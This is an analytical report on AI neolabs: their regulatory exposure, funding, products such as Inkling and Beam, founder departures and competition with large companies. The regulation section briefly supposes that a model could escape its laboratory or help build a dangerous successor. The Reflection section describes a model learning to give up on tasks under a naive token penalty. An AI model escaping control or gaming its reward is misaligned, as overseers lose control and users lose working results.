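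|---|---|
| Trains and tests the model, and releases nothing | No |
| Uses the model only to speed up its own research | Probably not |
| Trains a model it plans to release in the EU | It must notify the Commission, possibly before training ends |
| Uses the model internally for work that is essential to a service it sells in the EU | Probably yes |
| Offers the model in the EU through an app, a cloud service or a download | Yes |

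The early notification is a little odd, because the laboratory has to report a model that may still fall under the research exemption. The Commission reasons that companies book their computing power in advance, so they know before they start whether a run will pass the threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will. A laboratory that plans a European release therefore can't wait until launch day, but one with no plans to release anything can reasonably argue that it isn't a "provider".

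Europe is stricter than California about internal use in one respect. Some people at the frontier labs want to keep the strongest models internal and sell narrower products made with them. In California that wouldn't count as deploying the internal model, but under the Commission's guidelines it could count as placing the model on the market if the product depended on it. Internal use that affects people's rights in the EU, such as choosing between job applicants, could also count. Recursive could still let a model redesign itself for months without triggering the European rules, as long as no customers depended on that model.

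Some neolabs might also fall outside the rules because of what they build. The Commission normally expects a general-purpose model to produce language, or to turn text into images or video, and its examples exclude models that only play games or simulate physical systems. The rules might therefore not cover an AMI Labs world model or an early version of Ineffable's superlearner. The Commission can still include a model without language if it can do a wide range of tasks, which is what Ineffable hopes to build. The American acts cover only models trained on "a broad data set", and it is unclear whether an agent's own experience in a simulator counts as one.

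### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as some safety systems in products, by 12 or 16 months. It did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out. None of the 11 changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, affects the 10²⁵ threshold.

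One change gave the EU's AI Office stronger powers to demand information, evaluate models and order companies to fix problems. The office can also charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. A company with no turnover would owe nothing under this daily penalty, but it could still be fined up to €15 million, because the act's ordinary fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

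New York also changed its RAISE Act before the law took effect. The act originally covered companies based on how much they spent on computing, but the legislature replaced this with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the maximum fine for a first violation fell at the same time, from $10 million to $1 million.

### Letting outsiders in

Frontier labs have started to do more than these laws require. Anthropic and OpenAI had already let outside evaluators such as METR test some of their models. In October and November 2026, the two companies gave evaluators embedded access, which lets the evaluators work inside the companies.

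This kind of access can reveal things that an Illinois audit might miss. The auditor checks whether a company has met the act's requirements, including following its own safety framework, so a company could pass by carefully following a weak one. An evaluator who works inside the company can examine the models and watch how staff use them. That would be especially valuable at a laboratory with no product, because customers can't discover its mistakes.

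Nvidia's "rare access" to SSI's research isn't a substitute for an independent audit, because Nvidia was deciding whether to invest and now owns part of the company. Illinois bars an auditor from having any financial interest in the developer it audits, so Nvidia would not qualify. Recursive has published material from its first experiments for others to check, which is useful, but outsiders see only what the company chose to release after the work was finished.

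Government bodies can also test models before release, as the UK AI Security Institute has done with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A neolab with no release date would have to schedule such a test at some other point, perhaps before it gave a new model access to the lab's code. None of the state acts requires a developer without large revenue to disclose whether outsiders have tested its models, so a neolab that reports no outside tests may still have had them.

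### Revenue, compute or spending?

California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a revenue threshold does this fairly well for ordinary start-ups. A company with little revenue usually has few users it could harm and little money for lawyers. It also calculates its revenue anyway, so it knows each January whether the stricter rules apply.

A threshold based only on compute would cover more small companies every year as chips got cheaper. On the assumptions above, 10²⁶ operations cost about $145 million today. If the price halved every two years, they would cost about $36 million in four years, and many of the companies that could afford them would be well behind the frontier.

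These are good reasons to spare a company with little money, but the imagined neolab has $5 billion. Even if compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of what it had raised. Writing a safety framework would take some time away from research, which matters for a team of 50, but a company that can organise a training run on this scale can hire people to do it. A model could also escape from the laboratory or help to build a dangerous successor even if the company had no customers. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

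New York's original test would have covered the imagined laboratory. The test combined the 10²⁶ threshold with compute costs of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The laboratory's run costs at least four times that much. Such a test also exempts small companies, but based on their spending rather than their sales.

Thresholds based on compute or spending could miss neolabs because these companies are trying to get more out of less. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. If Flapping Airplanes found a method that needed a thousandth of the computing power, it could match the imagined laboratory's model with 3 × 10²³ operations, far below even the European threshold. The rules would therefore be less likely to cover more successful research. A threshold based on everything a company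 spends on AI research in a year, including failed experiments, would be harder to stay below than one based on a single training run.

A better rule for neolabs would apply the stricter duties to any frontier developer that passed either a revenue threshold or a yearly spending threshold. Regulators would need access to private companies' accounts to check spending, but they need the same access to check revenue.

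By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The legislature asked it to make sure that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced frontier developers". That description fits a company with $5 billion in the bank even if it has never sold anything. New York's new AI office can also consider extra reporting requirements through its own rules, without a new law.

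## What happened to laboratories that released products or lost founders?

Thinking Machines Lab launched a service in October 2025 and its first AI model in July 2026, and by August 2026 at least four of its co-founders had left. Mira Murati had started the company with former OpenAI colleagues in February 2025, and five months later it closed a seed round of about $2 billion. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, call this the largest seed round ever in Silicon Valley. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Nvidia, AMD, Cisco and the trading firm Jane Street also invested, according to the encyclopedia entry *Thinking Machines Lab*.

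Most reports put the company's value after the round at $12 billion. Axios reported a value of $8 billion before the new money, which would mean $10 billion afterwards.

### Tinker

Tinker, the company's first product, lets customers adapt an open model to their own work. The customer chooses a model and writes a short program that supplies either worked examples or a rule for scoring answers. Tinker does the training on its own chips, so the customer controls the data and the method without running a cluster.

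The service relies on a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of a language model multiplies its input x by a large grid of weights, W. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in W. LoRA freezes W and trains two much thinner grids, A and B, whose product acts as a correction:

output = Wx + BAx.

Suppose W has 6,144 rows and 6,144 columns, or about 37.7 million weights. If A has 32 rows and B has 32 columns, together they contain

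2 × 32 × 6,144 ≈ 393,000 weights,

about 1 per cent as many. Training them takes less hardware, and several customers can share one copy of W, as SiliconANGLE (2025) explains. A correction this small is good at teaching a format or a narrow skill, but it has less room for a large body of new knowledge.

In one demonstration, Thinking Machines asked its own model to train itself with Tinker. The model wrote a rule that gave an answer ten points if it avoided the letter "e" and none if it didn't. It then ran 96 training steps and tested the result, all in about 27 minutes.

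Most customers would have a harder time, because Tinker still requires a good deal of machine learning expertise, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. Its early users included researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley. *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates pays to use it for financial tasks. Tinker was the company's source of revenue in July 2026, but the company has not disclosed the amount. The $40 billion valuation it sought that autumn would require about $2.2 billion in annual sales at 18 times revenue, the high end for the top tenth of software companies.

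### Inkling

On 15 July 2026 the company released Inkling, a model it had trained from scratch, under a licence that lets anyone download, change and sell it. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, but it divides most of them into groups called experts. In most layers, a small network picks 6 of 256 experts for each token, and two more are always on. The model therefore uses only 41 billion parameters at a time. It learned from 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, so by the usual rule of thumb its pretraining took

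6 × (4.1 × 10¹⁰) × (4.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is just above the European threshold for systemic risk and about a ninth of the American one. At the rental prices and chip speed used earlier, the run would cost $15 million to $18 million, less than 1 per cent of the seed round. Most of the company's spending must have gone on other things, such as staff, experiments and later stages of training.

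Thinking Machines published a long list of test results. The table compares some of them with those of the best open and closed models the company listed.

| Test | Inkling | Best open rival | Best closed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, text only) | 29.7% | 40.1% (GLM 5.2) | 53.3% (Claude Fable 5) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 77.6% | 80.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 95.0% (Claude Fable 5) |
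| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 63.8% | 82.7% (GLM 5.2) | 89.5% (GPT 5.6 Sol) |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 43.9% | 57.0% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 77.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 79.8% | 81.4% (Nemotron 3 Ultra) | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| FORTRESS (refusing harmful requests) | 78.0% | 77.6% (Nemotron 3 Ultra) | 96.0% (Claude Fable 5) |

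The company admitted that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. Small differences in the table mean little, because some of the rivals' scores come from their own developers, who used different software to run the tests. But a gap of 19 points on Terminal-Bench is too large to be explained by differences in testing. Raschka notes that every Inkling score uses an effort setting of 0.99, so a customer who chooses a lower setting should expect lower scores.

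Inkling did better at forecasting, which might matter more to a hedge fund than exam questions do. Without web search, a test version scored 61.1 on ForecastBench, where the best of the six models compared scored 61.7. The developers had trained it on questions about real events whose outcomes were known, with a reward that was highest when it gave honest probabilities.

Ghaffary saw an opening for Inkling in the United States, where businesses were turning to free Chinese models to save money. But Inkling's final training used data from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Inkling* (2026) that the description of the training data contained "almost nothing of interest". The company did more on safety than most neolabs, hiring outside testers to look for dangerous abilities in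 areas such as weapons and hacking. Anyone who downloads the weights can still try to train away the model's refusals, and the company says it is studying how fine-tuning affects those refusals.

Thinking Machines gives Inkling away and hopes to earn money from Tinker, its service for helping customers adapt the model. This is a reasonable plan for a laboratory that can't match the best closed models, since many customers want a cheap model that does one job well. But the licence also lets cloud companies offer similar services, so Tinker has to be better or cheaper than theirs.

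Thinking Machines followed Inkling with a smaller version, Inkling Small. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that Inkling Small scored 40 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, one point below Inkling, with less than a third of the parameters. It did better than Inkling on some coding and reasoning tests but worse on agent tasks and factual knowledge. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that only selected partners had access to the company's most distinctive work, "interaction models" that process audio and video and keep track of time during a conversation, and that a public release would come later in the year.

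### The departures

The company began losing founders before it had a model. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and a spokesperson said he left for personal reasons. Kahn and Goldman note that some of Meta's offers to researchers had reportedly reached billions of dollars.

On 14 January 2026 Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, announced that Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz were returning to OpenAI. Zoph and Metz had co-founded Thinking Machines, and Schoenholz was on its founding team. The two companies' accounts agree that Murati dismissed Zoph but differ on why, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question. Murati told staff that the company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to a Core Memory report that Kahn and Goldman cite. Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had informed Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that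 she fired him on the Wednesday. Simo also said that OpenAI did not share the concerns about Zoph and that the hiring had been in progress for several weeks. Zoph and both companies gave Kahn and Goldman no comment on the record.

At least two more researchers were reportedly leaving that week. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mostly about money, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The same person described earlier frustration over Thinking Machines' unclear product plans, and suspected that Simo wanted to disrupt the company's fundraising. This is weak evidence about motives because it comes from one anonymous source who used to work for OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman add that neolabs may struggle to get enough chips. They also note that the three returning researchers would work under Simo rather than OpenAI's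 head of research, which may mean they wanted to build products.

Lilian Weng, another co-founder, stepped down in July 2026, the month Inkling came out, and also rejoined OpenAI. Axios's report included no explanation from Weng or the company. By November a third of the team had left, some for Meta, according to Стаценко in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

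Yet Thinking Machines Lab kept releasing models. On 5 November it announced Inkling 2 Small and a plan to raise $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion before the new money, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*. That brief is machine-written and describes the start of a fundraising round, not its completion.

These events cast some doubt on the idea that investors pay mainly for famous founders. The company failed to raise money at a $50 billion valuation around the time the January group left, when it had Tinker but no model. Later in the year, with fewer founders and a model, it could seek a $40 billion valuation, more than three times that of its seed round. Investors may have relied partly on the working model instead of the founders' reputations. They may also have become more enthusiastic about AI, and Nvidia, which was in talks in September to supply about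 half the money, has its own reasons to invest.

### Reflection AI

Reflection AI took longer to release a model and promised more. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of Google DeepMind, started it in 2024. Its first product was Asimov, a tool for understanding large bodies of code, which ran on other companies' models. The company then raised more than $2 billion to build an open model of its own. According to FutureSearch, it missed its first target of early 2026. In February, *Inside Reflection* (Heath, 2026) reported that Antonoglou hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" later that year.

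Reflection presented its model, Beam, on 5 October and released the weights on 16 October. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes it as an option for Western companies and governments that can't or don't want to use Chinese models. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that it trails the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, based on the companies' own scores. FutureSearch ranks it tenth among open models on the Artificial Analysis index. Reflection kept its promise to release a model in 2026 but fell short of its hope of having the best one. A larger version may follow in early 2027.

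Reflection instead emphasises how few tokens Beam needs. Customers pay per token, so a model with twice the price per token can still be cheaper if it uses a third as many. To get short answers, Reflection penalised the model for every unnecessary token during reinforcement learning. Antonoglou told Marshall that if a team does this naively, the model learns not to solve the task.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose a solved task earns 1 point and every 1,000 tokens cost 0.01. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time and uses 50,000 tokens can expect

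0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

The model would do better to give up at once and score about zero. If practice raises its success rate to 80 per cent and cuts its answers to 30,000 tokens, its expected score rises to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and trying becomes worthwhile. Reflection says it got past the first stage with more than 100 million practice attempts in four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At the rental prices used earlier, those chips would cost about $34 million to $40 million for the four weeks, or at most 40 cents per attempt.

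It is still hard to check whether customers save money. Reflection had not set a price when it released the weights, and its chart of scores against tokens leaves out DeepSeek, the Chinese company best known for efficiency. Neolabs that give their models away also compete with companies that can afford to do the same indefinitely. Meta released a larger open model, Muse Spark Open, the day before Reflection's release.

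Inception, the diffusion company, released its first Mercury model in February 2025, before it raised its $50 million that November. It had promised much faster replies, and reported more than 1,000 tokens a second on ordinary Nvidia data-centre chips. Investors could therefore test the company's central idea before funding it.

Reflection may not stay independent long enough to finish its larger model. The Financial Times reported on 10 October that Nvidia was in talks to buy the company or invest more in it. The talks were at an early stage, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026). Nvidia already had an $800 million stake. Constantin (2026) writes in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* that Nvidia could also hire Reflection's staff and take its technology without a lengthy regulatory review. No completed deal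 had emerged by early December.

### Hiring the team without buying the company

Three deals in 2024 established that method. A large company pays a start-up for a non-exclusive licence to its technology and hires its leaders and many of its researchers. The start-up passes much of the fee to its shareholders and continues with the remaining staff. The licence and job offers can take effect within days, whereas a purchase of that size would normally have to wait for approval from competition authorities. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger, but allowed it.

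The figures below come from press reports, because the companies disclosed few terms.

| | Inflection and Microsoft | Adept and Amazon | Character.AI and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 |
| Money raised before | About $1.5 billion | About $415 million | About $190 million |
| Payment | About $650 million | At least $330 million | About $2.7 billion |
| Who moved | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most staff | David Luan, other co-founders and much of the team | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 of 130 staff |
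| What investors got | 1.1 to 1.5 times their money | Roughly their money back | About 2.5 times their money in the 2023 round |
| What remained | A business selling AI to companies | A small team working on agents | A chatbot company largely owned by its staff |

The fee Inflection received was less than half of what it had raised, so the fee alone couldn't have repaid every investor in full. Unspent cash may have covered part of the gap, and Microsoft was also an investor. Character.AI's investors did well because they had bought in at a valuation of $1 billion and were bought out with Google's money at about $2.5 billion. Shazeer reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars.

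The neolabs of 2026 sold their shares at much higher prices. The seed investors in Thinking Machines paid $2 billion for about a sixth of the company. If Google had paid it $2.7 billion on Character.AI's terms, and all shareholders had split the money equally per share, those investors would have received

$2.7 billion ÷ 6 = $450 million,

less than a quarter of their money. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and staff receive anything when the company is sold. That could return the whole $2 billion, but only if the contract treats a licence with job offers as a sale. Investors who remember 2024 have good reason to insist that it does.

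How the remaining staff fare depends even more on the terms of the deal. At Character.AI they reportedly received cash for the shares they had earned, and they kept a business with millions of users. In July 2025, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding company Windsurf and hire its chief executive's team. Many of the remaining employees at first expected little or nothing, but a few days later another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company and included all of them in the payout.

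An ordinary purchase is simpler, because the buyer takes over the whole company and its obligations. In 2026, AMD bought World Labs for $8.2 billion after the laboratory had released its first products, and SAP agreed to buy Prior Labs. It is hard to tell from a purchase whether a laboratory could have survived alone. Closures are harder to spot than purchases, because a neolab with several hundred million dollars can lose researchers for years before it runs out of cash, and it has no customers to complain when the work stops.

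### Why do founders leave so soon?

Axios offers four explanations for why founders leave. Many are researchers who would rather do science than run a company. Many AI laboratories build such similar things that moving to a competitor hardly feels like changing sides. Starting an AI company has become so easy that founders haven't struggled enough to feel bound to theirs. And companies can't easily keep founders with money, because competitors offer fortunes too, and some founders have already sold shares or worry that AI will soon threaten their own jobs.

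The first explanation, a taste for research, fits some founders better than others. It fits Shazeer, who went back to Google to help lead Gemini, which is large-scale research. It doesn't explain why Suleyman left Inflection to run Microsoft's consumer AI business, a larger management job than the one he had, or why Zoph joined the product side of OpenAI, where Metz and Schoenholz reported to him. It also doesn't explain why Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta, as he was better known as an investor and entrepreneur than as a researcher.

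The similarity between Thinking Machines' work and OpenAI's better explains why some co-founders returned to OpenAI. Both companies train language models, so the co-founders could resume familiar work with far more chips. If this is the main cause, founders should stay longer at laboratories whose methods no frontier lab has adopted, such as Ineffable or AMI Labs. Both are still too young for anyone to test that.

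Adept's history supports the third explanation. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, who co-wrote the transformer paper, left Adept within about a year to start Essential AI. Most of those who left later joined large companies, so the ease of starting a new company can't have drawn them away, though it may have weakened their attachment to Adept.

Money is the explanation with the most direct support. Ilya Sutskever said that Meta's offer let Gross turn a stake into cash, and Kahn and Goldman's source gave money as the main reason for the January departures. The part about early share sales remains unproven here, because no public record shows that Tulloch, Zoph, Metz or Weng had sold any shares. Leaving so early may even have cost the January group money, since start-up employees commonly earn none of their shares until they have worked for a year, and the group left about 11 months after the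 company began. But founders often negotiate better terms, and theirs are private.

All four explanations also apply to founders who stayed. Murati and Sutskever both turned down Meta, and Antonoglou was still at Reflection when it released Beam. At Thinking Machines, the chief executive stayed and co-founders left. Control may explain this, since Murati can outvote the rest of the board and the co-founders had less power to give up. Safe Superintelligence doesn't fit this pattern, because Gross was its chief executive when he left for Meta, although its technical team already reported to Sutskever, who replaced him. In the 2024 deals, the chief executives left and took much of the team with them. An investor can partly guard against the loss of one founder by backing a laboratory with several strong researchers. A deal that takes most of the team is harder to prevent, because the person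 who decides whether to accept it is also being offered a job.

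## Did progress at the large companies weaken the case for neolabs?

In January 2026 Kate Clark reported that many leading AI researchers thought models like ChatGPT and Claude had "effectively hit a dead end" and would never match human intelligence. The large AI companies disputed this, according to the article that JL reposted. Clark called these researchers a "large subset" and cited no survey, so their number is unclear. If they were right, the large companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the wrong method, and a small laboratory with a better one had a real chance against them.

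People make two claims when they call language models a dead end. The strong claim is that systems built on them can't reach human-level intelligence, however much companies spend. LeCun comes closest to saying this. The weak claim is that they might get there, but another method would be cheaper or more reliable. Flapping Airplanes needs only the weak claim to be true, because a model that learned from far less data would be valuable even if the established method kept working. The events of 2026 made the strong claim much less plausible but had much less effect on the weak one.

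### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of the strong claim because a model can't copy the answer from its training text. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years ago people mocked language models for failing to multiply reliably. By mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

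In August 2026 an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open mathematics problems. OpenAI said that finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens at the prices it charges for its Sol model (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). On 6 October OpenAI released another 372 results and said that one agent working from one prompt had produced almost every result (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026).

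According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 problems in the October release as fully solved, and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. For 42 per cent, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days it withdrew three of the other proofs or formal claims and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

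The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result for roughly 9 per cent of them. The computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Almost any neolab could have afforded that, but none could have bought access to the model, because OpenAI had not released it.

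Companies can make their results look better by choosing which problems to attempt, so djbinder ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than were solved between 1992 and 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. The problems solved recently include the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with help from internal Claude models.

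The models also weren't mainly searching for counterexamples, which might take more computing power than insight to find. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model used the trick, and two papers based on it, to solve two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as possible. Applying an idea in unfamiliar places is a large part of what people mean by generalising, so this is some evidence against Sutskever's complaint that models generalise badly. The model used an idea that people had published,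 which also gives some reason to doubt Ineffable's plan to do without human data.

These results don't completely refute the strong claim. A model could surpass people in mathematics while remaining worse at running a hospital or repairing a boiler. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a proof is either right or wrong. And frontier labs add reinforcement learning to pretraining, so Silver and Sutton may still be right that models that only imitate text are a dead end. If so, the large companies had already moved beyond such models without a neolab's help.

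The commercial value of the proofs is also uncertain. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected people who understood the new ideas to find some eventually. An investor can therefore accept every proof as correct and still doubt that language models will ever do most jobs, though it is now much harder to argue that these models can't produce new ideas.

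### Easy questions that models still get wrong

The best evidence for the weak claim comes from Google, one of the large companies. In November 2026 Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 questions that most people can answer easily. In one, the test-taker looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, they name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

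The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers wrote the questions in groups of four similar versions and also measured how often a model was right consistently, across repeated tries and across versions. On that measure the best five averaged 86 per cent. They scored 100 per cent when one success in four tries was enough, so they were evidently able to do the tasks, but not every time.

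This matters for long jobs. Suppose an agent has to complete 50 easy steps, gets each one right 97 per cent of the time, and never notices its mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets through the whole job is

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22 per cent.

With 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, the chance of success rises to about 95 per cent. Real agents do better than this because they catch some of their own errors, but a method that made models slightly more accurate could still make them much more useful.

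Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text, so companies can't fix the problem just by spending more on each answer. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

These tests probably make the models look worse than they would on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so their 86 per cent is a score on questions selected to be harder for models. Scores on such tests can also improve quickly. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 text questions on everyday reasoning, was designed so that ordinary people would beat the best models. Its makers have now crossed out their claim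 that people outperform every model they tested. The human average was 83.7 per cent, from only nine people.

LeCun could reasonably say that he would expect these visual errors from systems that learned mainly from text. But the errors don't show that a world model would do better. The questions require written answers, so AMI Labs would first have to connect its model to a language model, as Meta's researchers did with V-JEPA 2.

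### The spending gap

Even a laboratory with a better method has to compete with companies that can spend far more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which are mostly for data centres and the equipment in them.

| Company | Planned for 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $600 million |
| Alphabet | $195 billion to $205 billion | $530 million to $560 million |
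| Microsoft | $170 billion | $470 million |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion | $370 million to $400 million |
| Total | $720 billion to $740 billion | About $2 billion |

At that rate, the four spend as much as Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion seed round in about 14 hours. They would need 20 days to spend the $40 billion that Radical Ventures says neolabs have raised in total.

The comparison exaggerates the gap in research, because much of this money buys computers that the companies rent to customers, including neolabs such as Thinking Machines and Ineffable. Anthropic, a closer competitor, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is probably more than SSI has ever raised, although Anthropic also has to run its models for millions of users.

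In the whole of 2023, Anthropic spent just $433 million. A neolab with $1 billion therefore has more money than Anthropic needed for computing that year, when it was already a frontier lab. Unfortunately for the neolab, the frontier has moved. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has risen 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Suppose a frontier run costs $500 million when a neolab starts its research. If the trend continues for two years, a run will then cost

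$500 million × 3.5² ≈ $6.1 billion.

The neolab's $1 billion would have paid for two such runs at the start, but now pays for only a sixth of one. Slow research is therefore expensive for any laboratory whose method eventually needs a test at frontier scale. Axios argued in November 2025 that even the smartest approach would need billions in infrastructure, and that promising start-ups without it might sell themselves to the tech giants. World Labs' sale to AMD fits that prediction fairly well.

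The large companies can't increase their spending without limit either. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion over the past year, down 70 per cent from the year before. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day after its results disappointed investors. The companies still expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. If shareholders forced them to cut back, the gap would narrow, but Alphabet might also have less money to invest in neolabs.

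### Do falling costs help newcomers?

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

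Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, find that the price of a given level of quality fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. They attribute about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. But they also find that running the best models has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because those models are larger and reason for longer. So it keeps getting more expensive for a newcomer to match the current frontier, even though matching last year's quality gets cheaper.

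Lower model prices help a neolab with its research. Discovery Loop, for example, uses other companies' models to run experiments, so it can run more experiments for the same money. Lower prices also reduce the cost of serving customers, but they make it harder to earn back the cost of training a model.

The earlier example of a laboratory that spent $10 million on training shows how much harder. It kept $10,000 a day after running costs, so at a steady price it needed 1,000 days to recover its money. Now suppose the price of that quality falls 13-fold a year, the laboratory's running costs fall equally fast, and it serves the same number of tokens. All the money it will ever keep comes to

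$10,000 × 365 ÷ ln 13 ≈ $1.4 million.

It would need about seven times as many customers from the first day to recover the $10 million. Lower prices usually increase use, so a real laboratory might manage this, but its competitors' prices would be falling too.

A neolab whose main advantage is low cost faces a similar problem. The table shows how long its lead would last if it stopped improving and the rest of the industry kept getting cheaper.

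| The neolab's initial advantage | If industry costs fall 13-fold a year | If they fall 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times cheaper | 11 months | 17 months |
| 100 times cheaper | 22 months | 34 months |
| 1,000 times cheaper | 32 months | 52 months |

A tenfold saving would be an excellent research result, but it might give a neolab a lead of less than a year. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models are less of a threat to frontier labs than they look, because the labs' own models are also getting cheaper at every level of performance. Those falling prices are a difficulty for Thinking Machines and Reflection, which both give models away and compete partly on cost.

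A laboratory with a new ability is in a better position, at least briefly, than one with a cheaper version of an old ability. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level of performance, by a factor of about 75 a year. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The premium for reliability might last longer. These estimates are based on benchmark scores, which don't measure whether a model gives the right answer every time. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the gap between what models could do in several tries and what they did consistently ranged from 8 percentage points for the best of the 18 models to 80 for the worst.

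### Could a new method make the spending matter less?

Neolab investors reply that the large companies' spending gives them an advantage only in the current method. Sequoia's David Cahn, who invested in Flapping Airplanes, told Clark that people in their mid-twenties have historically done the best science, and gave Einstein as an example. That is a weak argument for investing in a laboratory that needs expensive chips. A better argument is that a new method could change how many chips a laboratory needs.

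In the earlier training example, 10,000 chips took about two and a half weeks to train a model on 10 trillion tokens. If a better method taught the model as much from 10 billion tokens, with no extra computing per token, the same chips would finish in 25 minutes. The investor Gavin Baker has argued that learning from fewer examples would cut demand for training chips. If he is right, some of the large companies' data centres would be a poor investment, and a neolab with $1 billion would have plenty of computing power.

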